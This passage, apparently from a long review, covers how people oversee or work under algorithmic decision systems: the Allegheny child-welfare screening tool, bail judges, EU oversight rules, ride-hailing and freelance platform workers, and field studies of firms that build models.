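| "Mandatory" | Any score | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Not mandatory | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

The workers did take the tool into account. Among cases that a correct score would have marked mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the launch, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. Yet they investigated these high-risk families about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Other staff then visited the families and, in the band from 11 to 15, opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

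The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones, and they still investigated 57 per cent of the families that the tool had wrongly marked mandatory. They may not have noticed a fault, because a worker who read the family's history herself could have reached a sensible decision without knowing that the tool was missing part of that history. A score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed, so the study cannot show that the workers would make better decisions than a tool that worked properly.

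Cheng and colleagues later studied racial disparities in the same county. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises their findings: the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found little change in racial disparities when the county adopted the tool. The two results are consistent if the workers' overrides offset the disparity the tool would otherwise have added. The smaller racial gap is a benefit the tool alone would not have produced, though it does not prove that individual decisions were more accurate.

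The score came only from administrative records, but the workers had also listened to the caller, who might have described a child alone in a flat that evening. They could also open the records and see entries that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. The tool showed one number for a whole family, based on the highest-scoring child, and critics quoted in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* complain that it labelled people "risky by association". A worker could ask which child the report was about. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes research finding that call screeners relied more on the family's circumstances than on the predicted risk, partly because the tool predicted something slightly different from what they had to decide.

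### Why the call workers did better

The bail and Allegheny results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether workers could make up for a broken one. The bail judges might also have caught a gross error if the algorithm had made one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with clerical mistakes. They tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

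Both groups had *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the score omitted, but they worked in very different conditions. The judges got most of theirs from the same printed report that displayed the score. They usually decided before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. The call workers could draw on a conversation and had time to look things up.

Poor feedback may explain why the judges did not improve with experience. A judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and when police rearrest a released defendant, a different judge usually hears the case. The recruiters were also unlikely to manage the people they hired. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not say whether call workers heard how their investigations ended, so it is unclear whether feedback explains the workers' success.

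The judges and call workers had different kinds and amounts of training. The judges had all learned how the scoring system worked, while the call workers had learned to assess families before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that learning this way helped, and ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. If not, the protection that workers provide would weaken as the experienced ones leave, as Bainbridge feared would happen with plant operators. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

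Overrides also depend on who will get the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in Kentucky in which judges sometimes received a recommendation and sometimes did not. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed. Albright's results are consistent with a recommendation protecting a judge from blame if a release goes wrong. Whoever decided to add the recommendation therefore changed many rulings without telling judges anything new about the defendants.

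More scrutiny of judges does not necessarily improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that before contested elections, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The clearest counterexample to Allegheny comes from an American immigration agency, whose risk tool stopped recommending release for anyone in June 2017. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool then made many more recommendations to detain, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Officers and supervisors had full authority to resist the change to the tool, yet they let nearly all of it take effect. Unlike the Allegheny fault, this change was deliberate, and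 supervisors may have enforced it because they took it to be agency policy.

### Green's case against oversight laws

Many laws assume that a person with the power to override a system will protect the public from its errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee rubber-stamp each decision. Fourteen stress human discretion, which Green thinks people mostly use badly. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it.

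Green's more serious charge is that these policies make faulty systems acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff and then, when critics point to errors, promise that the same staff will catch them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score because they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and that its use then needs a better defence than the judge's discretion.

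The promise of human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the people who bought the system chiefly responsible.

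Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited, and the more a decision calls for individual judgment, the weaker the case for automating it. The agency would also need evidence that the algorithm is accurate and that its staff can oversee it. Developers would test that oversight with members of the public and then with practitioners. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written justification. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they adopt surveillance technology.

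The bail study appeared after Green's article and strengthens its first half. The Allegheny result is harder to reconcile with the article. Green mentions it but weighs it against a larger number of discouraging results. The review he proposes might have stopped the health-cost label before a hospital ranked anyone by it, because he wants agencies to look for poor stand-in measures. But the Allegheny fault arose in the live database, so no approval process would have found it in advance. Green also wants agencies to track overrides after launch, and an unusual pattern might have revealed the fault, but only because workers were able to override the score.

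### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The *National Law Review* reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems.

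The American bail court would have met many of these requirements. Its judges were trained in the scoring, could see every factor behind a score and could override it for any reason, yet most of them did worse than the score alone. The call workers in Allegheny knew little about how their tool worked and thought it unreliable, according to research summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. They still made up for many of its errors because they knew about the families. Article 14 focuses on overseers' understanding of the system, but in these two places their knowledge of the case seems to have mattered more.

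Green's objection that the draft Act took effective oversight for granted largely applies to the final version of Article 14. The article requires providers to make oversight possible but does not say how many errors an overseer should catch. Article 27 comes closer to what Green wants. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess their effect on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee the systems. They must notify a regulator of the result but do not need the public's approval.

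### The person being judged

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that researchers on oversight usually focus on whether the professional using the system, such as a judge or caseworker, exercises sound judgment. They neglect whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Green's proposal has a similar gap, since a council could approve a screening tool without hearing from any family that the tool will later score. One remedy is a right to human review afterwards, but Green points out that this leaves people to pursue the mistake themselves after it has harmed them.

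Ji argues philosophically and does not test whether giving people more say would improve decisions, but the bail records suggest it might. Defendants appeared by video from the jail, usually after the judge had decided, and she seldom asked them anything. The risk report contained nothing about their finances, although judges often required them to pay bail to get out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than their colleagues did to defendants' money, mental health and drug problems, all of which a defendant could have told the judge about.

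## Field studies of platform workers: what they decide at each step

The defendants in the bail study had almost no say in how the algorithm or the judge assessed them. Software also assesses ride-hailing drivers, but they make their own decisions all day. Uber's software offers them trips, sets their pay and can lock them out of their accounts. Fieldwork among drivers shows which decisions they make and which the company made before they logged on.

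### Driving, interviewing and reading forums

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied ride-hailing for seven years for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). She recalls in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work* that she also drove part-time for three years and never spoke to an Uber employee. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark interviewed Uber drivers and spent nine months reading drivers' forums for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016).

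Researchers who drive for a platform see what the app displays and how long they have to respond. Forums collect complaints from many drivers, although people with a grievance are probably more likely to post. Neither method shows what would have happened to a driver who had chosen differently.

Cameron's main idea comes from Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Burawoy worked for ten months as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago, where operators earned a bonus for output above a quota. They called earning it "making out" and treated it as a game. They kept back finished parts for a bad day and stayed on good terms with the men who supplied their tools. By custom, they reported no more than 140 per cent of the quota, because managers might have raised the quota if they had.

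Burawoy became absorbed in the game too. He argued that playing it produced consent to its rules, since an operator trying to beat a quota is not disputing that there should be one. Consent here means willing effort, which a worker can give while disliking the company. Cameron asked whether an app could produce the same effect without a foreman or a shop floor.

### One shift, step by step

The table shows what a hypothetical driver in London decides at each step of an evening's work, though the details vary by city, company and year.

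| Step | What the driver decides | What the company has already fixed | What the driver can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going online | When to work and for how long | How many drivers it admits and which hours it pays for | Any bonuses on offer |
| Choosing an area | Where to wait | How prices respond to demand and who gets each request | Where prices are high at that moment |
| Accepting or declining | Whether to take a trip | The price, his pay and the time he has to answer | The pickup point and, in many places, the destination and his pay |
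| Route | Whether to follow the app's directions | The destination and, usually, most of the pay | The traffic around him |
| Conduct | Whether to chat and how to handle a problem | The rules of conduct and the complaints procedure | The passenger's behaviour |
| Rating | What score to give the passenger | How a passenger's score affects the driver | His average, but often not the reasons for it |
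| Pay | Whether to query it | The formula and the company's share | His own pay, but not what the passenger paid |
| Deactivation | Whether to appeal | The grounds and the appeals process | A notice, sometimes without a clear reason |

His first choice, whether to work at all, is his widest, because he can stay at home without asking anyone. But Uber has decided which hours it will pay for. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged on and ready to accept a trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues report in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) that Uber still pays only for driving to a pickup and carrying the passenger. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data-protection law to obtain their records. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition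 of working time but £15.98 by the tribunal's, before costs such as fuel.

Those two figures imply that drivers spent about 46 per cent of their time waiting. In *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports a similar share, 30 to 50 per cent, from its interviews with gig workers around the world. One British driver pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once. He can choose his hours, but his earnings in those hours depend partly on how many other drivers Uber has admitted.

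Once online, the driver chooses where to wait. Drivers on the forums that Rosenblat and Stark read warned one another against chasing high prices, which could vanish before a driver arrived. Drivers cannot always tell whether they have chosen badly. Cameron once sat in the rain near Dupont Circle in Washington for three hours, watching other people get into cars but receiving no requests. Support staff told her she was logged on and eligible for rides. The next day, the company apologised for a fault in its system.

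Experience helps a driver choose an area only if prices keep following the patterns he has learned. In February 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which lets the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. To test how much past experience would still help, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly, and they interpret this as a loss of drivers' accumulated knowledge. The results are too inconsistent to establish that loss, because a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may have been able to learn the new pattern.

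When a request arrives, the driver can accept or decline it. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber gave drivers only seconds to answer and hid the destination, so they could not tell whether a trip would pay. In many places, Uber now shows drivers the destination and their pay before they answer. It still hides the passenger's price and forbids British drivers from asking. One driver who did ask learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

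Drivers also have to guess what will happen if they decline a trip. One told Binns and colleagues that after turning down two trips, he would wonder whether the system was ignoring him and accept the next "whether it suits me or not". The researchers could not confirm that Uber punishes drivers for declining trips, but the suspicion alone can make a driver accept more of them. In *Platform-Capital's 'App-etite' for Control* (2020), Alex Veen, Tom Barratt and Caleb Goods reached a similar conclusion about food couriers in Australia. The companies tracked couriers closely, withheld information they needed to choose between orders, and kept the rules for judging their performance obscure.

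During the trip, the driver usually knows more than the software about the road and the passenger, but that knowledge does not always help him. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India, as well as 21 executives, business leaders and workers' advocates. Drivers complained that the apps made no allowance for well-known traffic jams on the way to a pickup. A driver stuck in such a jam cannot change the rule that counts him as late, even though he knows the cause of the delay.

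Drivers may also have to explain decisions they did not make. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean on-demand transport service that Hyundai runs. The drivers dealt with mismatches between the software's decisions and passengers' expectations. For example, a passenger might object when the vehicle turns away from her street to collect someone else. The software has already planned the detour, but the driver can affect how she feels about it.

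The passenger then rates the driver. When Rosenblat and Stark did their research, Uber drivers whose average fell below about 4.6 out of 5 risked losing their accounts. Drivers can try to please each passenger, but they have no say in the cutoff. An automated check penalized one of the Indian workers for not wearing his company T-shirt, even though he had sent the app a selfie in it.

Once a driver has been paid, he can only decide whether to complain. Binns and colleagues found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its average share of fares stayed at 25 per cent, but its median share rose to 29 per cent. Uber tended to take a larger share of the more expensive trips. At the median, a driver keeps £71 of every £100 in fares instead of £75, so he has to bring in 5.6 per cent more in the same time to earn what he did before.

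Binns and colleagues had records for 114 drivers covering the year before and the year after the change. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07; 93 of them earned less and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear difference in hours or experience between the two groups, though the drivers whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more trips. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from the new pricing.

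The last step is deactivation, when the company locks a driver out. One man told Cameron that he had lost his account for three days after being accused of making an inappropriate remark to a woman. The company then apologised because its system had confused him with another driver. He had earned nothing meanwhile and could not pay a utility bill. In his case, a quick review by someone who could check the complaint would have helped more than being able to make many small choices during a shift.

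### Frequent choices within narrow limits

Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver completes about a dozen rides in a typical shift but has more than a hundred interactions with the algorithm. She calls the resulting choices "constant and confined", meaning that the driver makes them often but each one has only a few possible outcomes.

In the cloud-cost example, latitude mostly shrinks from the first decision to the last. A driver's latitude also shrinks within a trip, because accepting it settles the destination and most of the pay, but the next request gives him much the same options again. The company sets the limits on those options and can change them overnight, as it did with dynamic pricing. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had all agreed to it because they had no other option.

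A driver makes decisions throughout a shift, but many of them change his income very little. When the company raises its share of fares, that one decision affects every driver's income.

Cameron sorts drivers' behaviour into two sets of tactics. Drivers using engagement tactics generally follow the app's prompts and hope to benefit from doing so. Drivers using deviance tactics manipulate their input to the system, for instance by switching the app on and off or declining several rides to push up the price. On the day before Thanksgiving, one driver in a college town waited outside the dormitories and declined airport trips until one paid $160 instead of the usual $40.

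His choice clearly affected his income, so his influence was real. But he also stayed logged on until he accepted a trip, on a day when Uber needed drivers. Cameron argues that both sets of tactics make drivers feel skilful and keep them online, which is one of the company's main aims. Berkman Klein Center's *how micro choices and games motivate gig workers* (2024) quotes her as saying drivers felt able to make "important, strategic choices". A driver who is busy beating the app, like Burawoy's operators, has less reason to ask who set its terms.

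The evidence that choice produces this consent is weaker than the evidence that the choices exist. Many drivers told Cameron that they liked the work, but some also said that it paid better than Walmart or a petrol station. They might have liked it just as much with half as many choices. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar drivers whose apps gave them different amounts of choice, and none of these studies did that.

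Drivers who dislike the work can also leave before anyone interviews them. In *Selling the self*, a review of research on platform work, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) cite evidence that a typical Uber driver stays for less than six months. An earlier version of Cameron's study, *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, describes consent on platforms as more fragile than previous theory had suggested, partly because the workers are independent contractors. They have less to lose by quitting than factory workers did in Burawoy's day.

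*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) disagrees more directly with Cameron's account, arguing that AI in the workplace has not generally produced the kind of consent Burawoy saw, because algorithmic management relies on closer surveillance and opaque decisions. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) describes a recent survey report by Eurofound, an EU agency, in which more than 40 per cent of platform workers reported problems such as intrusive monitoring and limited autonomy. This finding is consistent with both accounts, since some workers may enjoy the game while others see mostly the surveillance.

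Cameron, Conzon and Lam add that some of drivers' skill is useful only on one platform. A driver who has learned how Uber's prices rise and fall cannot use that knowledge at a competitor with a different formula. The more effort he has put into the game, the more he loses by leaving, even if he never accepted its rules as fair.

### Freedom over method, control through ratings

Online freelancers have more room to choose than drivers do. For *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2018), Wood, Graham and colleagues interviewed 107 people in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who did jobs such as transcription, writing and data entry for distant clients. They also surveyed 679 workers in the two regions. In the survey, 72 per cent said they could choose or change the order of their tasks, and 74 per cent said they could choose or change their methods.

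The two platforms monitored some work as it happened by recording keystrokes and taking screenshots, but the workers got around this easily. One Kenyan freelancer knew the software took a screenshot once every ten minutes and did as he liked for the other nine. A woman in the Philippines watched YouTube on a second screen that the software could not see. Many workers welcomed the monitoring because the platform guaranteed payment for monitored hours.

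Ratings controlled workers much more effectively. Clients scored each finished job, and the platform placed workers with high scores higher in search results, where they received more offers. Wood and colleagues conclude that control operated at the end of the work, leaving people free to do it however they wished.

The work was hard despite this freedom. Over half of those surveyed had to work at very high speed, and 80 per cent said that clients' demands set their pace. Many lost sleep because their clients were in distant time zones. Formally, they could refuse a job that arrived at midnight, but dozens of competitors might bid for it within minutes. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, many of them had a poor fallback if they refused.

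Workers with strong reputations could replace a client who made unreasonable demands, while newcomers struggled to get hired at all. Among people doing low-skilled work, those near the top of the income range earned 19 times as much as those near the bottom. The sample was not random, and fewer than a third of invited workers on each platform responded, so the figures may not hold for freelancers generally. They do suggest that people working under the same rules can differ greatly in how much freedom they have.

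Hatim Rahman studied what happened when a platform stopped telling freelancers how it rated them. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), he spent more than three years interviewing freelancers, collecting documents and observing one of the largest freelancing platforms as a registered user. Under the old system, most freelancers had such high scores that clients could barely tell them apart. The platform introduced a new score whose criteria it did not disclose, partly to help clients distinguish between freelancers.

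Freelancers knew that the score mattered but could not work out how to raise it. Some experimented by taking different kinds of projects to see whether the score changed. Others limited their activity on the platform to protect a good score. Their responses depended on how successful they already were, how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had recently fallen. A freelancer with few other sources of work had more reason to keep experimenting.

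The freelancers were as free as before to choose how they worked, but they no longer knew which choices the platform would reward. Crozier's maintenance workers gained power because they understood a problem that the rules did not cover. In Rahman's case, the platform gained power by creating the uncertainty and keeping the knowledge needed to resolve it. Hiding the criteria may have made the scores harder to manipulate, but it also prevented honest freelancers from learning what counted as good work.

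### Whether resistance changes the rules

Most of the gaming in these studies changes one worker's results without changing the system. The Thanksgiving driver quadrupled his pay for one trip, but the next driver faced the same formula. The freelancer with a second screen avoided the monitoring, but his rating still depended on the client. Workers usually had to act together or get help from a court or government to affect the upstream choices.

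During fieldwork in Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan saw rapid-delivery workers switch off their accounts and stop accepting orders. The strikers said the company had cut their pay while paying new recruits more for the same work. Some workers whose pay had not changed joined them in solidarity. The company raised its payments, and the strike ended.

Each striker chose not to log on, which the app allows any worker to do. A worker who does this alone loses an evening's pay, but when enough workers do it together, the company cannot deliver its orders. Kumar and Narayanan do not say whether the company changed its pay formula or only the amounts, or how long the increase lasted. One of their interviewees said that some platforms had deactivated workers who took part in protests.

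The Indian workers understood unexpectedly well where the decisions came from. When the researchers asked who controlled orders and pay, workers named supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". Kumar and Narayanan contrast this belief with the automated management of the work. Software may well have made the individual decisions, but people had chosen its rules and raised the payments during the strike.

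Public pressure has sometimes changed how a platform calculates pay. In February 2019, the grocery-delivery company Instacart stopped counting customers' tips towards its guaranteed minimum payments, after workers publicised the practice. The change also affected workers who had never complained. Publicity may work best against a rule that customers can easily understand and dislike.

Ranking rules have changed too. In Italy, unions challenged Deliveroo's system for deciding which couriers could book shifts first. It lowered the ranking of couriers who missed a shift or cancelled it late, whatever their reason. In a ruling dated 31 December 2020, a Bologna court held that this discriminated against workers exercising their right to strike, among others. Deliveroo had already stopped using the system, but the ruling gave other companies a reason to examine their own rankings.

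Governments can set part of the pay formula. In 2019, New York City introduced a minimum rate for ride-hailing trips, based on each trip's time and distance and on the share of working time drivers spend with passengers. The rule raised pay, but Uber and Lyft later restricted when some drivers could log on, because time spent without passengers now increased the required rate.

A company can also reverse a concession. After California passed a law in 2019 that could have made drivers employees, Uber let drivers there see more about a trip before accepting it and, in some places, set their own price multiple. Voters exempted the company from the law in November 2020, and in 2021 Uber withdrew the price-setting feature and restricted access to the trip details. It said that drivers had declined too many trips, which suggests that it removed these choices partly because they had a noticeable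 effect.

Platforms also vary in how tightly they control workers. Binns and colleagues cite an ethnography by Kusk and colleagues in which couriers for the delivery company Wolt saw its management as less harsh than Uber's. A platform that needs skilled or scarce workers may have to offer more freedom than one with plenty of recruits. These cases show that workers can influence formulas and ratings, but not how often they succeed, because failed strikes and unanswered complaints attract less attention.

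### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union has tried to give platform workers rights at several of these steps. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. Its provisions cover both individual decisions and the design of the system.

For individual decisions, the Directive forbids platforms from leaving a worker's dismissal to an algorithm. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, workers will be able to ask a person to review significant automated decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The man who lost his account for three days would have had good reason to use these rights, since he knew he had not made the remark. But the platform has up to two weeks to answer a request for review, and he could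 not afford to lose even three days' pay.

A person's involvement may also be nominal. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court heard the cases of several British drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the staff's role in most of them was little more than symbolic. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer who sees only the fraud score is likely to approve what the software recommends.

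The design provisions apply before any particular decision. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) explains that platforms may not use data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the worker is off duty. Platforms must also assess the risks of their data processing. Human Rights Watch notes that companies must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or change it substantially. This rule would probably cover a change such as dynamic pricing.

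Consultation doesn't give workers a veto, so a platform could hear its drivers' objections to a new pay formula and still adopt it. The Directive requires more where individual decisions reveal a wider problem. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions with workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must take steps to address it, including changing or dropping the system if necessary. Complaints about single cases can therefore lead to changes in the system's design.

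The Directive also presumes that workers are employees where the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. The platform then has to prove otherwise, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. This could affect pay more than any right to an explanation, because employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage. Negotiators kept the presumption but gave up on common EU-wide criteria for applying it, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, in *Платформы довольны* (2026), incorrectly reported that the final Directive had dropped the presumption.

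Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which drew on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Spain already had its own presumption of employment from 2021, and Belgium from 2023.

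National versions of the directive differ. Poland's draft would let its labour inspectorate reclassify workers as employees and would extend the presumption of employment to intermediaries that supply workers to platforms, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). *A window of opportunity at risk* finds that the debate in Germany has increasingly narrowed to employment status. The rules on algorithms have received less attention, even though they are the part that deals directly with how platforms assign and judge work.

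Estonia chose to adopt only the minimum that the Directive requires. Its draft required a person to take part in decisions to block accounts. Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, welcomed the draft because drivers would remain independent contractors. In ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, Kaire Holts, who researches platform work at Tallinn University of Technology, said that one Estonian platform had lobbied strongly during the drafting. Platforms will have to consult workers' representatives under the new rules, but those representatives seemed to her to be missing from the talks.

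## Field studies inside firms and agencies that build or use algorithms

Inside a firm or public agency, the people who design an algorithmic system may work near those who use it, whereas platform drivers seldom meet anyone who can change their pay formula. A researcher who spends months inside the organization can watch designers and users negotiate what the system will do.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score

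Passi and Barocas (2019) followed one such negotiation in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company they call DataVector. Its subsidiary "CarCorp" collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car on finance, and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep paying for them.

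His colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the car the person wanted in stock. The business team eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Because each dealer had its own approval process, the project became a matching problem, in which a model would predict which dealer was most likely to lend to each person.

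The data scientists then found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. They advised the company to collect this information, and meanwhile both teams looked for a substitute in the data they had. People with higher credit scores get approved more often, and CarCorp had approximate scores for about 10 per cent of its leads, so the teams now planned to predict the rest. American law barred the company from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and its suppliers used overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500. The business analysts offered a way to simplify the task, since market research and, to some extent, word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval.

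| What the team wanted to predict | Who or what led to this version | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a lead is "good" | The project manager's wish to keep dealers | Any agreed meaning of "good" |
| Whether a dealer can finance the person | Discussion within the business team | Other ideas of quality, such as a match with the cars in stock |
| Which dealer is most likely to lend | Differences between dealers' approval processes | People whom no dealer seems likely to finance |
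| The person's credit score range | The shortage of data on dealers' decisions | Differences between dealers |
| Whether the score is above 500 | The business analysts' rule of thumb | Everyone below 500 |

The last version still had trouble with people in the 476–525 range, who could be on either side of the line. The data scientist's models separated them little better than chance, and free tax statistics did not help. The team considered buying credit bureau data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

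Nobody consulted the people who wanted loans. The final version's simple threshold would have hidden anyone with a score below 500 from every dealer, including dealers who had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the matching version was fairer, because it would have repeated dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, while the threshold might have introduced dealers to customers they had overlooked. The team debated neither effect. As with the health-cost label, the team replaced the quantity the organisation cared about with the one that was easiest to obtain.

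The case supports the idea that latitude shrinks as work proceeds, but it doesn't fit the idea that one person sets the objective at the start. The objective changed several times, in some cases because data were missing. Dealers who didn't share their approvals influenced the definition of a good lead without attending a meeting. By the end, one business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, a problem the team had created during the project. Since CarCorp never used the model, the study cannot show how much these choices would have affected borrowers.

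### Recruiters return to a hiring system

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports on two years of observing the development of a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers initially wanted to get the hiring experts "out the loop" because they hoped data would show what made a good candidate more reliably than recruiters could. They ended up combining the model with the recruiters' expertise.

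Developers and recruiters learned from each other. Working closely with the technology made both groups reflect on how they reached their own conclusions, and the developers alternated between excluding the recruiters' knowledge and including it. Data alone might not be enough because, although a model can find applicants who resemble the firm's best employees, someone has to decide which employees are the best and whether a shared trait is relevant to the job.

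Developers inside a large organisation often have no formal authority over the experts whose knowledge they need, so they cannot order a recruiter to explain how she recognises a promising applicant. Her expertise gives her some power, as it did for Crozier's maintenance workers, but she may lose part of that power if she shares what she knows and the developers can turn it into a rule that works without her.

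The recruiters do not seem to have feared this. In a related book chapter, *Hiring algorithms*, the same researchers report that human resources professionals, who had long wanted a more prominent place in organisations, embraced an AI hiring tool and used it to reshape their own roles. *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (Van den Broek, 2022), a thesis based on three years with a supplier of hiring software and its main client, concludes that AI standardised work practices as well as adding to what the organisation knew. The profession may therefore have gained standing while some recruiters lost some freedom over how they assessed candidates.

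Hoffman and colleagues found that recruiters who often overruled a finished hiring test chose workers who left sooner. The recruiters in van den Broek and colleagues' study contributed earlier, while the developers could still change the system. This might be a better use of their knowledge because a useful insight would then affect every applicant, but a prejudice would too. The ethnography describes how people built the system but does not compare the quality of the hires, so it does not show which effect was larger.

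### Labels passed down from the client

Many models learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, and companies often outsource this *data annotation*. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks doing fieldwork at two companies that labelled images. They found that clients' categories and priorities shaped the labels far more than one would expect from earlier research, which often blamed biased labels on annotators' own opinions.

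A hypothetical annotation job shows how the room for interpretation shrinks at each step from client to annotator. A carmaker wants software that recognises people in street photographs. It can ask for any categories, and it chooses "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle". A manager at the annotation company cannot add a category for wheelchair users, but she can fill gaps in the instructions, for instance by deciding that someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The annotator then gets a photograph of a woman standing astride a bicycle at a red light. He can label her a pedestrian or a cyclist. If he thinks the software should treat people in wheelchairs differently, he cannot record that on the labelling screen.

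The annotator can still draw an outline carefully or carelessly, and he can ask his team leader about a doubtful case. He has some upstream influence, but only if other people pass his question on to the client. If the client then issues a new instruction, thousands of labels may change. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators largely took the categories for granted, as a technical matter for others to decide, which makes such questions less likely. In Simon's terms, the client had supplied the premises and the annotators reasoned from them.

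In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Julian Posada (2022) later compared an Argentine outsourcing company with three platforms that gave annotation work to Venezuelans. Their evidence included 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. They concluded that insecure work and economic dependence made people obey the instructions, while labelling screens and performance measures left little room to interpret the data differently. An annotator who sees a mistake in the categories has little reason to report it if he expects to lose the next job for doing so.

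### Radiologists who questioned the AI and radiologists who did not

The people who use a finished system can also differ in how much they do with it, even within one organization. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists who used AI tools in three departments of a major American hospital. One department looked for breast cancer, another looked for lung cancer, and the third estimated children's bone age, which doctors use to check whether a child is growing normally.

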